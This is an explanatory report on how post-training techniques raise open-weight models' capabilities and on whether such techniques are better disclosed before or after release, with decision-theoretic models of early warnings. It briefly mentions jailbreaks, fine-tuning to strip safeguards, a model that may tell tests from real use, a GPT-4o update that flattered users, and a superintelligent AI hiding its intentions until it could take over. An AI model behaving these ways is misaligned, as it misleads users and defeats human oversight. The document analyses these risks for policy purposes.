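# Learning about capability-enhancing AI techniques before or after a model's open release

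## How techniques raise a model's capability, and what open release changes

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its output for any input. Anyone can download, run and modify such a model; Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known examples. The published weights never change, but people keep finding techniques that make the model more capable. They train it further, connect it to tools or let it work longer on each problem, and it then completes tasks that it failed when its developer tested it. Developers and regulators may learn of such a technique while the weights are still private, or only after release, when nobody can take the weights back. How much the timing matters depends on how the techniques work and on what each party can do at each stage of a release.

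### From base model to working system

A model of this kind is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each weight is the strength of one connection. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one of these models. In pre-training, the developer runs the network over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which contains broad information but is poorly suited to any particular job. Developers then refine it in post-training, which uses less computing power and a lot of human labour.

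For release decisions, a post-training enhancement is any technique that raises a model's capability after its initial large training run. Some of these techniques change the weights. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples; a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring attempts, such as programs that passed their tests. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Thinking Machines, an American AI company, did something close to this with its first model, Inkling. The final training phase used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

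Other techniques don't change the weights. Prompting changes the model's input text, for example by adding an instruction to work through a calculation step by step. Users can also give the model tools, which can be as simple as a calculator or a search engine. Scaffolding, also called a harness, is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a work loop, so that a coding model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Users can also improve results just by using more computation, either by letting the model reason for longer or by having it generate a hundred answers and keeping the one that passes a check.

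Most of these techniques are cheap compared with pre-training. In Epoch AI's 2023 survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, every technique had a one-time cost of less than a tenth of the cost of pre-training, and often less than a thousandth, although a few made each use of the model up to about a hundred times more expensive. The survey predates today's reasoning models, whose reinforcement learning takes more computation. Even so, many people who could never afford pre-training can afford to improve a base model that someone else provides.

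Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares post-training to a Formula 1 season. A team starts the year with a new chassis and engine, spends the season improving aerodynamics and systems, and often gains more from that work than from the new chassis. Similarly, the average test score of OLMoE, a small open model, rose from 35 to 48 between two versions with most of the pre-training unchanged.

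### What a tester could have seen

Was the extra capability in the base model all along? For release decisions a lot hangs on this, because a tester can only find what is there to find. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate techniques that make existing behaviour more reliable from techniques that extend what a model can practically reach. They start from a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers but penalises the model for drifting away from its base version. The ideal result of such training is

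$$q(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y|x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0(y|x)$ is the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how tightly the training holds the model to its base version, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The training multiplies probabilities that already exist.

If a base model solves a problem in 1 of 100 attempts, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with $\beta$ at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^5$, about 148. The trained model then solves the problem 60% of the time. A tester who had tried the base model once would almost certainly have seen it fail, while one who had tried it 100 times would have had a 63% chance of seeing at least one success, which would have served as a warning. This is why testers use elicitation, the effort to bring out the most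 a model can do so that a test does not understate its capability.

If $p_0$ is practically zero, multiplying it achieves nothing, and the capability has to come from somewhere else, such as a stronger teacher's answers, a search procedure or a tool. Testers can't discover that kind of gain beforehand by asking the model repeatedly. They need the technique itself, or at least to know that it exists. Li and Liu's boundary depends on the budget, since an answer that doesn't appear in a hundred attempts may appear in a million, so it is a guide to thinking about a gain and won't classify every technique clearly.

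A model's headroom is the difference between the capability it showed when tested at release and what later techniques get from the same base model. An overhang is capability that existing models could show with little extra effort but that nobody has yet brought out.

### The release timeline

Before openly releasing a model, a developer may offer hosted access, in which people use the model only through the developer's servers. The developer can also publish the weights without this stage.

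| Stage | What the developer can still do | What a regulator can still do, where the law allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Filter the training data, change the design, stop | Ask for plans, set testing rules |
| Internal testing | Search for the worst case, bring in outside auditors, postpone or cancel | Test the model, ask for a limited release |
| Hosted access | Watch for misuse, change safeguards, bar users, withdraw the model | Order the developer to limit or suspend access |
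| Publication of weights | Choose the version and the date, up to the moment of upload | Object or forbid, up to the same moment |
| Later modification by others | Warn users, stop its own downloads, offer a safer replacement | Press hosting platforms to remove copies, help defenders |

Developers must choose some safeguards long before they release a model. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes joint research in which removing harmful material from the training data resisted later malicious fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. A developer has to decide on this removal before pre-training. If it learns of a dangerous technique during internal testing, it can no longer use this safeguard unless it is willing to train again from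 the start.

Testing for an open release also has to cover modified versions of the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, advise developers to judge a model by the capabilities a well-resourced outsider could draw out through fine-tuning, and to retest when post-training methods or tools change. Their reason is that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result, which people without the skill to do this themselves can then download.

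A company can widen hosted access in stages before it releases a model's weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes starting with a limited group, widening to monitored general use, and perhaps adding hosted fine-tuning, where customers train the model on the company's servers and the company can still monitor use and revoke access. Giving the model to security teams early creates a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have it before its weights are public. Thinking Machines compares this to responsible disclosure in software security, where a vendor gets private time to ship a patch before anyone announces the flaw. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI followed a similar order with its GLM-5.3 model in 2026, giving access first to vetted security partners, then offering broader hosted access, and then releasing the weights.

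The regulator's column depends heavily on the country. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order calls for only a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models and creates no licence requirement, the legal journal Just Security notes. The government has still intervened before general access, asking OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, the German broadcaster DW reports.

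### When the discovery comes late

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people download more than three million times a month. OpenAI cannot roll back all the copies they have downloaded.

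In a more drastic case, on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the suspected cause as a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the return of access to July 1. The company had added safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Switching off a hosted model works equally well against a jailbreak, which only releases capability that the safeguards were holding back, and an enhancement, which adds capability.

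Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the directive's likely legal basis as the Commerce Department's power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department had used that power regularly for chips, but never so broadly. If the weights had been public, the same order could have stopped only downloads from Anthropic itself.

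A developer can have little time to withdraw a model after releasing its weights. In 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM 2, noticed that they had missed a required test for toxic output, and deleted the model within hours. By then several people had downloaded it and uploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

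Bengio and colleagues expect deleting a released model to stop many casual users, and UK AISI adds that a safer replacement can make a harmful model obsolete sooner. But a motivated user can keep a copy. New safeguards protect only those who choose to install them, and anyone who has the weights can switch off a filter or train the model to stop refusing. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists what the developer of a closed model can do about misuse, including updating safeguards and withdrawing the model, and describes these options as "lost permanently" once the weights are released.

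Hosted access isn't fully reversible either, because customers keep the outputs they have collected and a rival can train a student model on them. If someone stole the weights, a hosted model would be in much the same position as an open one, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case as of December 2025.

### What people learn, and who learns it

A researcher who discloses a technique for raising a model's capability may reveal only that it exists, or also how large the gain is, or the method itself. Knowing that the technique exists may be enough to justify a delay and more tests. An estimate of the gain lets a developer leave room for it without knowing the method. Epoch AI recommended such a "safety buffer", which means restricting a model if projected enhancements would carry it to a dangerous level. Disclosing the method gives malicious users the part they need, but it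 also lets testers reproduce the gain on their own model, where it may be larger or smaller than reported.

Who is told about a technique matters as much as what they are told. A developer's staff can respond directly by changing the training or the release. A regulator told in confidence can run tests and intervene as far as the law allows, while the method stays contained. Public disclosure informs defenders, rival developers and would-be attackers at once. A published method is as hard to recall as published weights, and it can be used immediately on open models already in circulation.

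Partial disclosure in the Fable 5 order left the government and Anthropic in effect agreeing that a method existed but disagreeing about how significant it was. The government's letter cited a national security concern without giving specifics. Anthropic received verbal evidence, examined a report that it believed to be the source, and replied that other public models could do the same thing. Confidentiality also leaves outsiders unable to judge what officials would do with an early warning. The US administration reportedly finalised its review framework in early August 2026 but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

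### Which decisions depend on timing

Early disclosure means that the people deciding on a release learn about a technique or its effect before the weights are public, and late discovery means that they learn about it only afterwards. The question is which decisions early disclosure can change compared with late discovery, and whether that affects what people can then do with AI.

A developer can decide only before release whether to publish a model, which version to publish, when, after which tests, and who gets access first. A technique discovered after release can inform these decisions only for the next model. Software companies can still patch their products, and security teams can still prepare for attacks, after the weights are out. Early disclosure gives them more time, which can help even when the developer publishes exactly as planned.

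None of this helps if nobody has invented the technique by the release date, or if the developer would release the model regardless. Even a changed decision may have little effect if users have a substitute, such as another model that gives them the same capability or another route to it. Many analysts therefore look at marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what the available substitutes already allow. An enhancement complicates that comparison because it may also work on the substitutes. The new model with the technique must then be compared with older models that also use it, and a gain that looks alarming on one model may add little to the difference between them.

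## The arguments for and against revealing techniques early

Developers and regulators can act early on a technique only if someone tells them about it, and AI safety researchers have disagreed for years about whether to reveal such techniques. Much of this debate took place in 2023 and was about AI agents, systems that use a language model to take a series of actions towards a goal. Agents were new then and mostly worked badly. Some predictions from that time are now easy to check.

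### The case for sharing

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argued for openness in mid-2023. The centre's evaluation team had been testing GPT-4 and Claude as agents, and had published its findings without transcripts or details of how it built the agents. Christiano thought the team should eventually share much more: test tasks, results, accounts of what the agents did well and badly, and even small improvements in agent design where it was hard to report the tests without them.

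He started from the claim that people underestimate AI systems and therefore take weak precautions. For example, a developer that underestimates its model may also underestimate the harm a thief could do with the weights, and guard them too loosely. Even a careful developer can make this mistake if it assumes that its model can't tell a test from real use. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI models, shows how small shortfalls can compound. If researchers get 90% of the available performance on each of nine aspects of a test, such as the scaffolding, they see only $0.9^9$, or 39%, of what the model can do. This figure is only an illustration, because the calculation treats the nine aspects as independent, and in practice a good tool can make up for a weak prompt.

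Christiano argued that governments respond mainly to the dangerous capabilities they know about, unless a dramatic accident comes first. Investors respond to the same information, and their money speeds up progress, but he expected that effect to be smaller. The people advancing AI already have a good sense of what the models can do, so it is mostly everyone else who learns from published tests.

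Christiano also worried about overhang. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they invested only millions in turning those models into agents, and agent design turned out to matter, a little extra effort could produce a big jump in capability once the incentives grew strong enough, probably with models more powerful than those of 2023. He called the neglected improvements "dry tinder". If researchers found the easy ones early, fewer would remain for later.

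He put numbers on this. Speeding up AI by one day through better agents would, he guessed, give back half a day later, and he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that a day is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because safety researchers can then study the real thing and governments are paying attention. If $r$ is the share of the day that comes back and $v$ is the value of a later day relative to a present one, the net effect of one day's acceleration is

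$$rv - 1$$

With $v = 2$, this is zero when $r = 0.5$, a gain of 0.8 days when $r = 0.9$, and a loss of the whole day when $r = 0$. For sharing information about capabilities, as opposed to speeding up agents, he estimated that the benefits were five to ten times the downsides. All of these figures are guesses, and he called the last one a wild guess.

Christiano was ambivalent about the effect of better agent design, though he tentatively thought it was positive. He would still have strongly discouraged anyone from pursuing it as a safety measure, since commercial researchers were already looking for the same improvements. One commenter pointed out that a reader can reject this part of the argument and still favour sharing test results, because the point about underestimation is reason enough to share them.

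He was also writing about sharing in general, and his colleagues had tested only models available through hosted access. Open release makes underestimating a model more harmful and the order of events more important. Someone who finds an overhang before release can tell the developer what capabilities it is about to release, whereas publishing the same technique afterwards improves every copy of the model, including those held by people the developer would have refused.

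### The case against

The AI safety company Conjecture had answered an earlier version of the overhang argument in February 2023, in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. Its researchers see no clear distinction between using up an overhang and discovering a new capability. They argue that showing people how to get more out of today's models makes AI more capable sooner, and that nobody knows in advance which capabilities are safe to bring out of which model. Their example is chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to reason step by step before it answers. For a few years, they write, hardly anyone knew about it outside a small group around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game. Once it became widely known, the labs began training models to do it.

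Christiano used the same example to argue the opposite. By his account, several people had the idea independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and it spread slowly because few people had access to the model and it didn't yet work very well. Both accounts can be true, because the idea was easy to have but took much longer to be used across the field. Publication therefore mostly sped up the spread. Not publishing could have caused some delay but would not have prevented the discovery.

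Conjecture also argued that small early advances compound, so that a slight push now brings dangerous AI much closer. A critic in the comments pointed out that under ordinary exponential growth, a discovery worth $\delta$ months of normal progress makes capability reach any level exactly $\delta$ months sooner, whether the discovery comes early or late, because it changes capability from $C_0e^{kt}$ to $C_0e^{k(t+\delta)}$. To have a bigger effect, the discovery would have to raise the growth rate $k$ itself, perhaps by attracting investment.

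The company's point about incentives is harder to dismiss. Capability research brings money and prestige, and any group can publish without asking the others, so the field will probably publish more than it should. If each researcher reasons that somebody else would have published soon anyway, the small accelerations add up. The critic replied that safety researchers also feel pressure in the other direction from colleagues who disapprove of capability work. That may be true, but most people who find these techniques are not safety researchers.

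Publishing a technique also gives it to people who want to do harm, and those who publish don't reliably do much to help defenders. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half released source code or prompts, but only 8 took a specific protective step, such as reporting a flaw, restricting access or advising defenders on AI-driven attacks. Papers that released code or prompts did this no more often than the rest (4 of 27 in each group).

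Other developers can take up a published method quickly. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, and outlined its training recipe. The next day, *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* described R1 as a true replication of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Fortune (2025) reported that by early February others were trying to rebuild the parts DeepSeek had not released, and that one engineer expected many companies to be looking for ways to distil R1's reasoning into smaller models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, replication attempts at other labs later suggested that the recipe could work without copying OpenAI's outputs.

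Revealing that a technique works can help others reproduce it, even if the researcher keeps the method secret. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough persuades others that they can do it too. Several labs followed o1 with reasoning models of their own. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information to go on.

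Some researchers therefore keep improvements in scaffolding to themselves. One who was testing whether language models can do science was willing to use ordinary prompting and fine-tuning, but not to keep refining the scaffolding, and especially not to publish the result. Somebody replied that the test itself would probably speed up progress more, since every lab can learn which direction works from good scores on a hard benchmark. Another sceptic declined to give a specific argument against scaffolding research, because a convincing one would have to explain how to build better scaffolding. This is consistent, but it means that people who disagree can't examine the argument.

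Whether to reveal a technique early depends largely on whether somebody else would have found it anyway, and one commenter on Christiano's essay proposed treating that as the main question. The commenter's example was ChaosGPT, an agent that someone built in 2023 and told to destroy humanity. If people will soon build such an agent anyway, trying a careful version in a controlled setting before the model's release is a clear improvement. But building a better version than they would have thought of, or building it much sooner, is probably a bad idea. The commenter admitted that nobody can sort every technique into one of these two groups in advance.

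Open release strengthens the case for looking for these techniques early. Many people can experiment on published weights for as long as they like, so someone is more likely to find any given improvement. A developer that finds it first, in private, has therefore usually just learned of it sooner, rather than created a danger that would never have existed.

### How agents turned out

Christiano considered agent research unusually safe to share because scaffolding splits a task into steps that a person can read. For any given level of capability, he preferred a weaker model with better scaffolding to a stronger model whose reasoning nobody could follow. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, agreed that sharing information about capabilities was good overall but disagreed on this point. He expected developers to train agents end to end, using reinforcement learning in complicated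 environments and rewarding success at the whole task. The model would then plan internally, and the legible scaffolding would disappear. He also said he knew of almost no tasks where elaborate scaffolding beat a good prompt. When someone mentioned Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that performed worse when its builders removed parts of the scaffolding, he accepted it as a good example.

Christiano offered to bet on his predictions. He expected tools and written reasoning to become increasingly important, and gave a 50% chance that splitting tasks among separate copies of a model would obviously help, by about as much as chain-of-thought prompting does. He expected end-to-end training to make at most a marginal difference, and the resulting models to still break tasks into steps that people could understand.

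By 2026, developers were training agents end to end. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) describes a way to do this inside the harness that the agent will later use. Training brought large gains in three of the four harnesses tested and moderate gains in the fourth. Christiano's guess that the difference would be marginal looks wrong, but the agents also haven't become the opaque planners that Habryka feared. According to METR, the nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both built around a simple loop in which the model takes an action, looks at the result and takes another. Both prompt the model to keep to-do lists for long tasks, and Claude Code can hand parts of the work to subagents.

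It is less clear how much the scaffolding itself adds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds, by the length of task that an agent can complete. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a bare loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, METR's agents worked alone, while companies build these products mainly for use with a person who checks in.

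Automatically improving scaffolding has had similarly mixed results. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let AI agents repeatedly rewrite their own scaffolding, or harness, and compared this with simpler uses of the same budget. On a set of command-line tasks, without access to the answers, the rewritten harness averaged 67.4% across three models, slightly below the original harness at 68.2%. Running each task five times and letting the model pick its best attempt gave 72.3%. In the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, however, rewriting the harness for each game beat the simpler method by 80%. Careful human design can also still help. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that adding software to track a task's state raised Claude Code's success rate from 69.7% to 77.2%. In the leaderboard data that Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied,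 the choice of scaffold sometimes mattered nearly as much as the choice of model.

A clever prompt or loop probably adds less capability now than it did in 2023, at least for tasks that developers have already trained their models hard on. Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture argued in *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* (2025) that companies race on to the next model before they understand the current one, leaving a lot of capability undiscovered. One commenter replied that reinforcement learning had already brought out most of what was easy to reach, and that this overhang had probably shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. The same commenter thought it plausible that determined elicitation could still make models much more useful for building bioweapons, which would make open-weight models more dangerous than they seem. Developers have little commercial reason to train for that, so the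 overhang may well remain in the capabilities that matter most for a release decision.

### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out the conditions under which publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. They were responding to a dispute about GPT-2, a language model whose full weights OpenAI withheld for several months in 2019. OpenAI and its critics had both borrowed their ideas from responsible disclosure in software security.

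Publishing a technique helps attackers only if they wouldn't have learned it anyway and are able to use it. It helps most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", among people with enough skill to apply a technique but not enough to discover it. The same two conditions apply to defenders, who also need a remedy that works and that people will adopt at a reasonable cost. Software flaws usually have such a remedy, since programmers can often write a patch within weeks and computers install it automatically. Flaws in mechanical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Nuclear technology is the extreme case, because a centrifuge design does nothing to help a country build better bunkers.

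Shevlane and Dafoe argued that much AI research is more like research on locks, whose flaws are hard to fix, than research on software, whose flaws can be patched. For example, criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can fix people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not consider the economic and scientific benefits of openness, which could still outweigh the harm.

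The case for revealing post-training enhancements early varies by field. If a new harness makes a model better at finding software flaws, defenders can use it to find and fix flaws in their own code. If it makes the model better at designing a pathogen, defenders may not be able to develop a vaccine in time. Thinking Machines' comparison of a defender-first window with responsible disclosure is therefore much more convincing for cyberattacks than for biology.

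Open release also changes who can use a published technique, because a technique is of little use to someone without a capable model to apply it to. A paper on scaffolding is therefore less dangerous while the model's weights are private, unless an older open model is a good substitute.

Shevlane and Dafoe disagree on one point with the commenter who wanted to make counterfactual discovery the main question. They count the chance that attackers will discover something for themselves, but they tell researchers to ignore the chance that another research group will publish it and to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a more careful version of Conjecture's complaint about small accelerations. The rule is good for a field that can coordinate, but without coordination, a researcher who holds back while five other groups publish protects nobody.

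### Waiting for visible harm

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that acting on early warnings is politically worthwhile. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he says he is neutral on open-weight models and proposes waiting. He argues that September 11 and COVID should have made clear that the public hates preparing for disasters but loves reacting to them. He concludes that people who worry about AI should campaign for preventive action only where waiting for the first harm would be too late.

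In his view, hacking fails that test. Criminals will use open models to break into computers. Either companies will lose billions of dollars and governments will then ban the models, or defenders will use their own AI to cope and no ban will be necessary. He thinks even bioterrorism can wait. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median non-state attack listed on Wikipedia killed no one. He expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and an anthrax mailing that killed two people would be enough to make governments panic.

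He makes an exception for takeover by a superintelligent AI. Such a system would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, so there would be no smaller harm beforehand to react to, and the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years.

Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase in effectiveness. How likely that is depends heavily on the speed of improvement. To use made-up numbers, suppose there is an average of one AI-assisted attempt a year. Getting from 2 to 1,000 takes about nine more doublings. If effectiveness doubles every four months, that takes three years, and the chance of no attempts in that time is $e^{-3}$, or 5%. If it doubles every month, the chance is 47%. Alexander replies that AI would also make attempts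 more frequent, and that hacking alone would probably get people's attention.

The increase could come quickly if a technique is discovered after models are openly released. A technique that works on open models people already have can improve them without anyone training and releasing a new one, and a ban after the first attack can't recall the copies. Alexander's picture of a gradual increase fits a succession of slightly better models more easily than a sudden improvement to old ones. Governments also sometimes act before harm occurs. The US order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 apparently followed a reported jailbreak, although those models were hosted and could still be switched off.

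His position is compatible with a lot of disclosure. He wants people who expect trouble to publish honest predictions but not campaign for a ban. A developer could still use the same information to choose a safer version of its model, which would use up no political capital.

### Telling only a few people

Much of the dispute is about publishing, so it applies less when a researcher privately tells a developer or regulator about a technique. Private disclosure also eases a dilemma that Alfour posed for METR and other evaluators. He argued that they either fail to find what a model can do and make everyone overconfident, or find it and end up doing capability research in public.

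METR already works partly in private. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the public report because of the sensitive information involved. METR concluded that the model posed a low risk, relying partly on what OpenAI had told it about expected capabilities, training and elicitation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts such information into minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure. Developers would discuss their elicitation techniques even at the minimal level, and could reserve the riskiest reports, such as those on biology, for evaluators with strong security.

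Researchers can also disclose only part of what they know. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gives overall results on how much language models help beginners with potentially dangerous biology, but omits any detail that would help someone do it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes, as one option, that researchers announce a finding, explain why they are withholding the material, and release it later. Both approaches protect the method, though a rival lab may be able to work it out from the announcement alone.

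Reporting a technique privately also has drawbacks. Christiano's argument about policy requires legislators and voters to know what AI can do, and a private report reaches very few of them. Software companies get no time to prepare unless someone tells them too. A developer that learns of a technique will probably want to use it in its next model, which would be the acceleration Conjecture feared, though at first only at one company.

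Private disclosure is harder for techniques that work on open models. A researcher who finds a way to improve one company's hosted model can tell that company, which controls every copy. If the technique works on most open models, the researcher would have to tell competing developers in several countries, including any that are about to release new weights, and by then the technique would hardly be secret.

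## When early knowledge is worth having: two formal models

A warning that a model will become dangerous is useful to its developer only if it can change a decision. Basic decision theory can put a value on such a warning and show which facts affect that value most, but it accounts for substitutes only crudely. A second formal model, published in 2026 for open-weight releases, tracks how attackers and defenders obtain a capability over time.

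### A perfect warning

Suppose publishing a model's weights brings a benefit $B$. With probability $p$, someone later finds a technique that makes the model dangerous, causing a loss $L$ larger than $B$. Withholding the weights has a payoff of zero. A developer who knows only these numbers expects a payoff of $B - pL$ from publishing, and should publish if $B$ exceeds $pL$.

Now suppose the developer learns before release, with certainty, whether the technique will turn up. It publishes in the safe case, which has probability $1-p$, and withholds the model otherwise, so it expects $(1-p)B$. The gain from knowing is

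$$(1-p)B - (B - pL) = p(L - B)$$

With the invented values $B = 10$, $L = 60$ and $p = 0.1$, publishing is worth 4 on average without a warning and 9 with one, so the warning is worth 5.

If $pL$ exceeds $B$, a developer without early knowledge would withhold the model. Early knowledge lets it publish in the safe cases, which is worth $(1-p)B$, so it can lead to more openness as well as more caution. In the example, early knowledge is worth most, about 8.3, when $p$ is one in six and a developer without it would be indifferent between publishing and withholding.

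Environmental economists worked out the general form of this calculation in the 1970s, for decisions such as whether to clear a forest. As Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains, the value of learning first is

$$E[\max] - \max E$$

The first term is the average result of choosing the best action after learning the facts, and the second is the best average result available without them. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns the facts can always do what they would have done anyway. Fisher points out that information has value here only while the decision maker can still postpone the project, and that postponing has value only if they learn something by waiting. A developer can no longer postpone release once it has uploaded the weights. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* likewise notes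 that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the ignorance. A developer that holds a model back for six months without testing it gains little from the delay, unless someone else finds the technique in the meantime.

### An imperfect warning

Real warnings are less reliable, and people don't always act on them. Four more numbers are enough to describe this:

- $s$ is the chance that a test detects the danger when it is real.
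- $f$ is the chance of a false alarm when the model is safe.
- $a$ is the chance that a warning changes the decision.
- $r$ is the chance that a substitute causes the same harm even if the developer withholds the model.

When the danger is real and the developer acts on a warning, it gives up $B$ and prevents an average loss of $(1-r)L$. When the warning is false, it gives up $B$ for nothing. Weighting each case by its probability gives

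$$V = a\big[\,s\,p\,((1-r)L - B) - f(1-p)B\,\big]$$

If the benefit, loss and probability stay the same, but $s$, $a$ and $r$ are 0.5 and $f$ is 0.1, the value is $0.5 \times (1.0 - 0.9) = 0.05$, a hundredth of the value of the perfect warning. The test raises an alarm 14% of the time, and only 36% of these alarms are true. Withholding the model after an alarm therefore prevents an average loss of 10.7 but gives up a benefit of 10, so it is barely worth doing.

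Some improvements help much more than others:

| One change to the example | Value of early knowledge |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.05 |
| The developer always acts on a warning ($a = 1$) | 0.10 |
| No false alarms ($f = 0$) | 0.50 |
| The test always detects a real danger ($s = 1$) | 0.55 |
| No substitutes ($r = 0$) | 0.80 |

Substitutes matter most in this example, and better testing can't remove them. Making the developer more responsive achieves little because the warnings are so poor. If false alarms rose above about 11%, the test's value would become negative, and the developer would do better to ignore it. This doesn't contradict Fisher's result, which assumes that people use information well. A company committed to withholding a model after every alarm can end up worse off by testing.

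The formula also assumes that the developer loses the whole benefit with each false alarm, as if it had cancelled the release permanently. If further tests reliably sorted true alarms from false ones, and the delay from a false alarm lost only a tenth of $B$, the value would rise to about 0.46. A quick, reliable second test can therefore achieve nearly as much as eliminating false alarms.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for rigorous cost-benefit analysis before a weight release, because the release is irreversible. But nobody has measured $p$, $L$ or $r$ for a real model, and detection rates are also uncertain. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability. It mentions a model that gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw people discovered only after the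 model's release.

The calculation also assumes a single technique, a choice between publishing and withholding, and a decision maker who counts everyone's losses, whereas a company may count only its own. In the example, a developer that bears less than a sixth of the loss of 60 would publish even if it were certain of the danger, because its share would be smaller than the benefit of 10. Early knowledge would be worthless to that developer, though a regulator with the power to intervene could still use it.

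### If the developer can withdraw the model

Suppose the developer offers the same model through hosted access and switches it off once the danger becomes apparent. If it is online for a fraction $k$ of the time it would otherwise have been in use, and benefit and harm both accumulate evenly, late discovery costs $k(L-B)$ instead of $L-B$. Perfect early knowledge is then worth

$$k\,p(L-B)$$

With $k = 0.1$, that is 0.5 in the example instead of 5, so a developer of a hosted model loses a tenth as much by learning from experience. With the imperfect test, the value of early knowledge falls from 0.05 to −0.4 if the developer still gives up the whole benefit after a false alarm, so it would do better to launch the model and watch it.

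The size of $k$ depends on how quickly the harm becomes visible. If an attacker can do all the damage in a day and nobody notices for a month, the developer prevents none of it by withdrawing the model. Hosting may also bring a smaller benefit than open release, for example to users who need to keep their data on their own machines.

Hosted access also lets a developer put off open release. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) presents an economic model in which a company decides each period whether to open its AI model. Opening it is irreversible, whereas keeping it closed earns revenue and lets the company choose again next period. The company is weighing profits, but the option to wait is also valuable to anyone who expects to learn about techniques later.

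### Who finds a substitute first

The single number $r$ does not capture who finds a substitute or when. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models both. In the paper, a laboratory already has an AI model that is useful for attack and defence, and chooses among four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, immediate open release with default safeguards, or immediate open release with minimal restrictions. Commey ranks these policies by their net benefit to society, giving later effects less weight.

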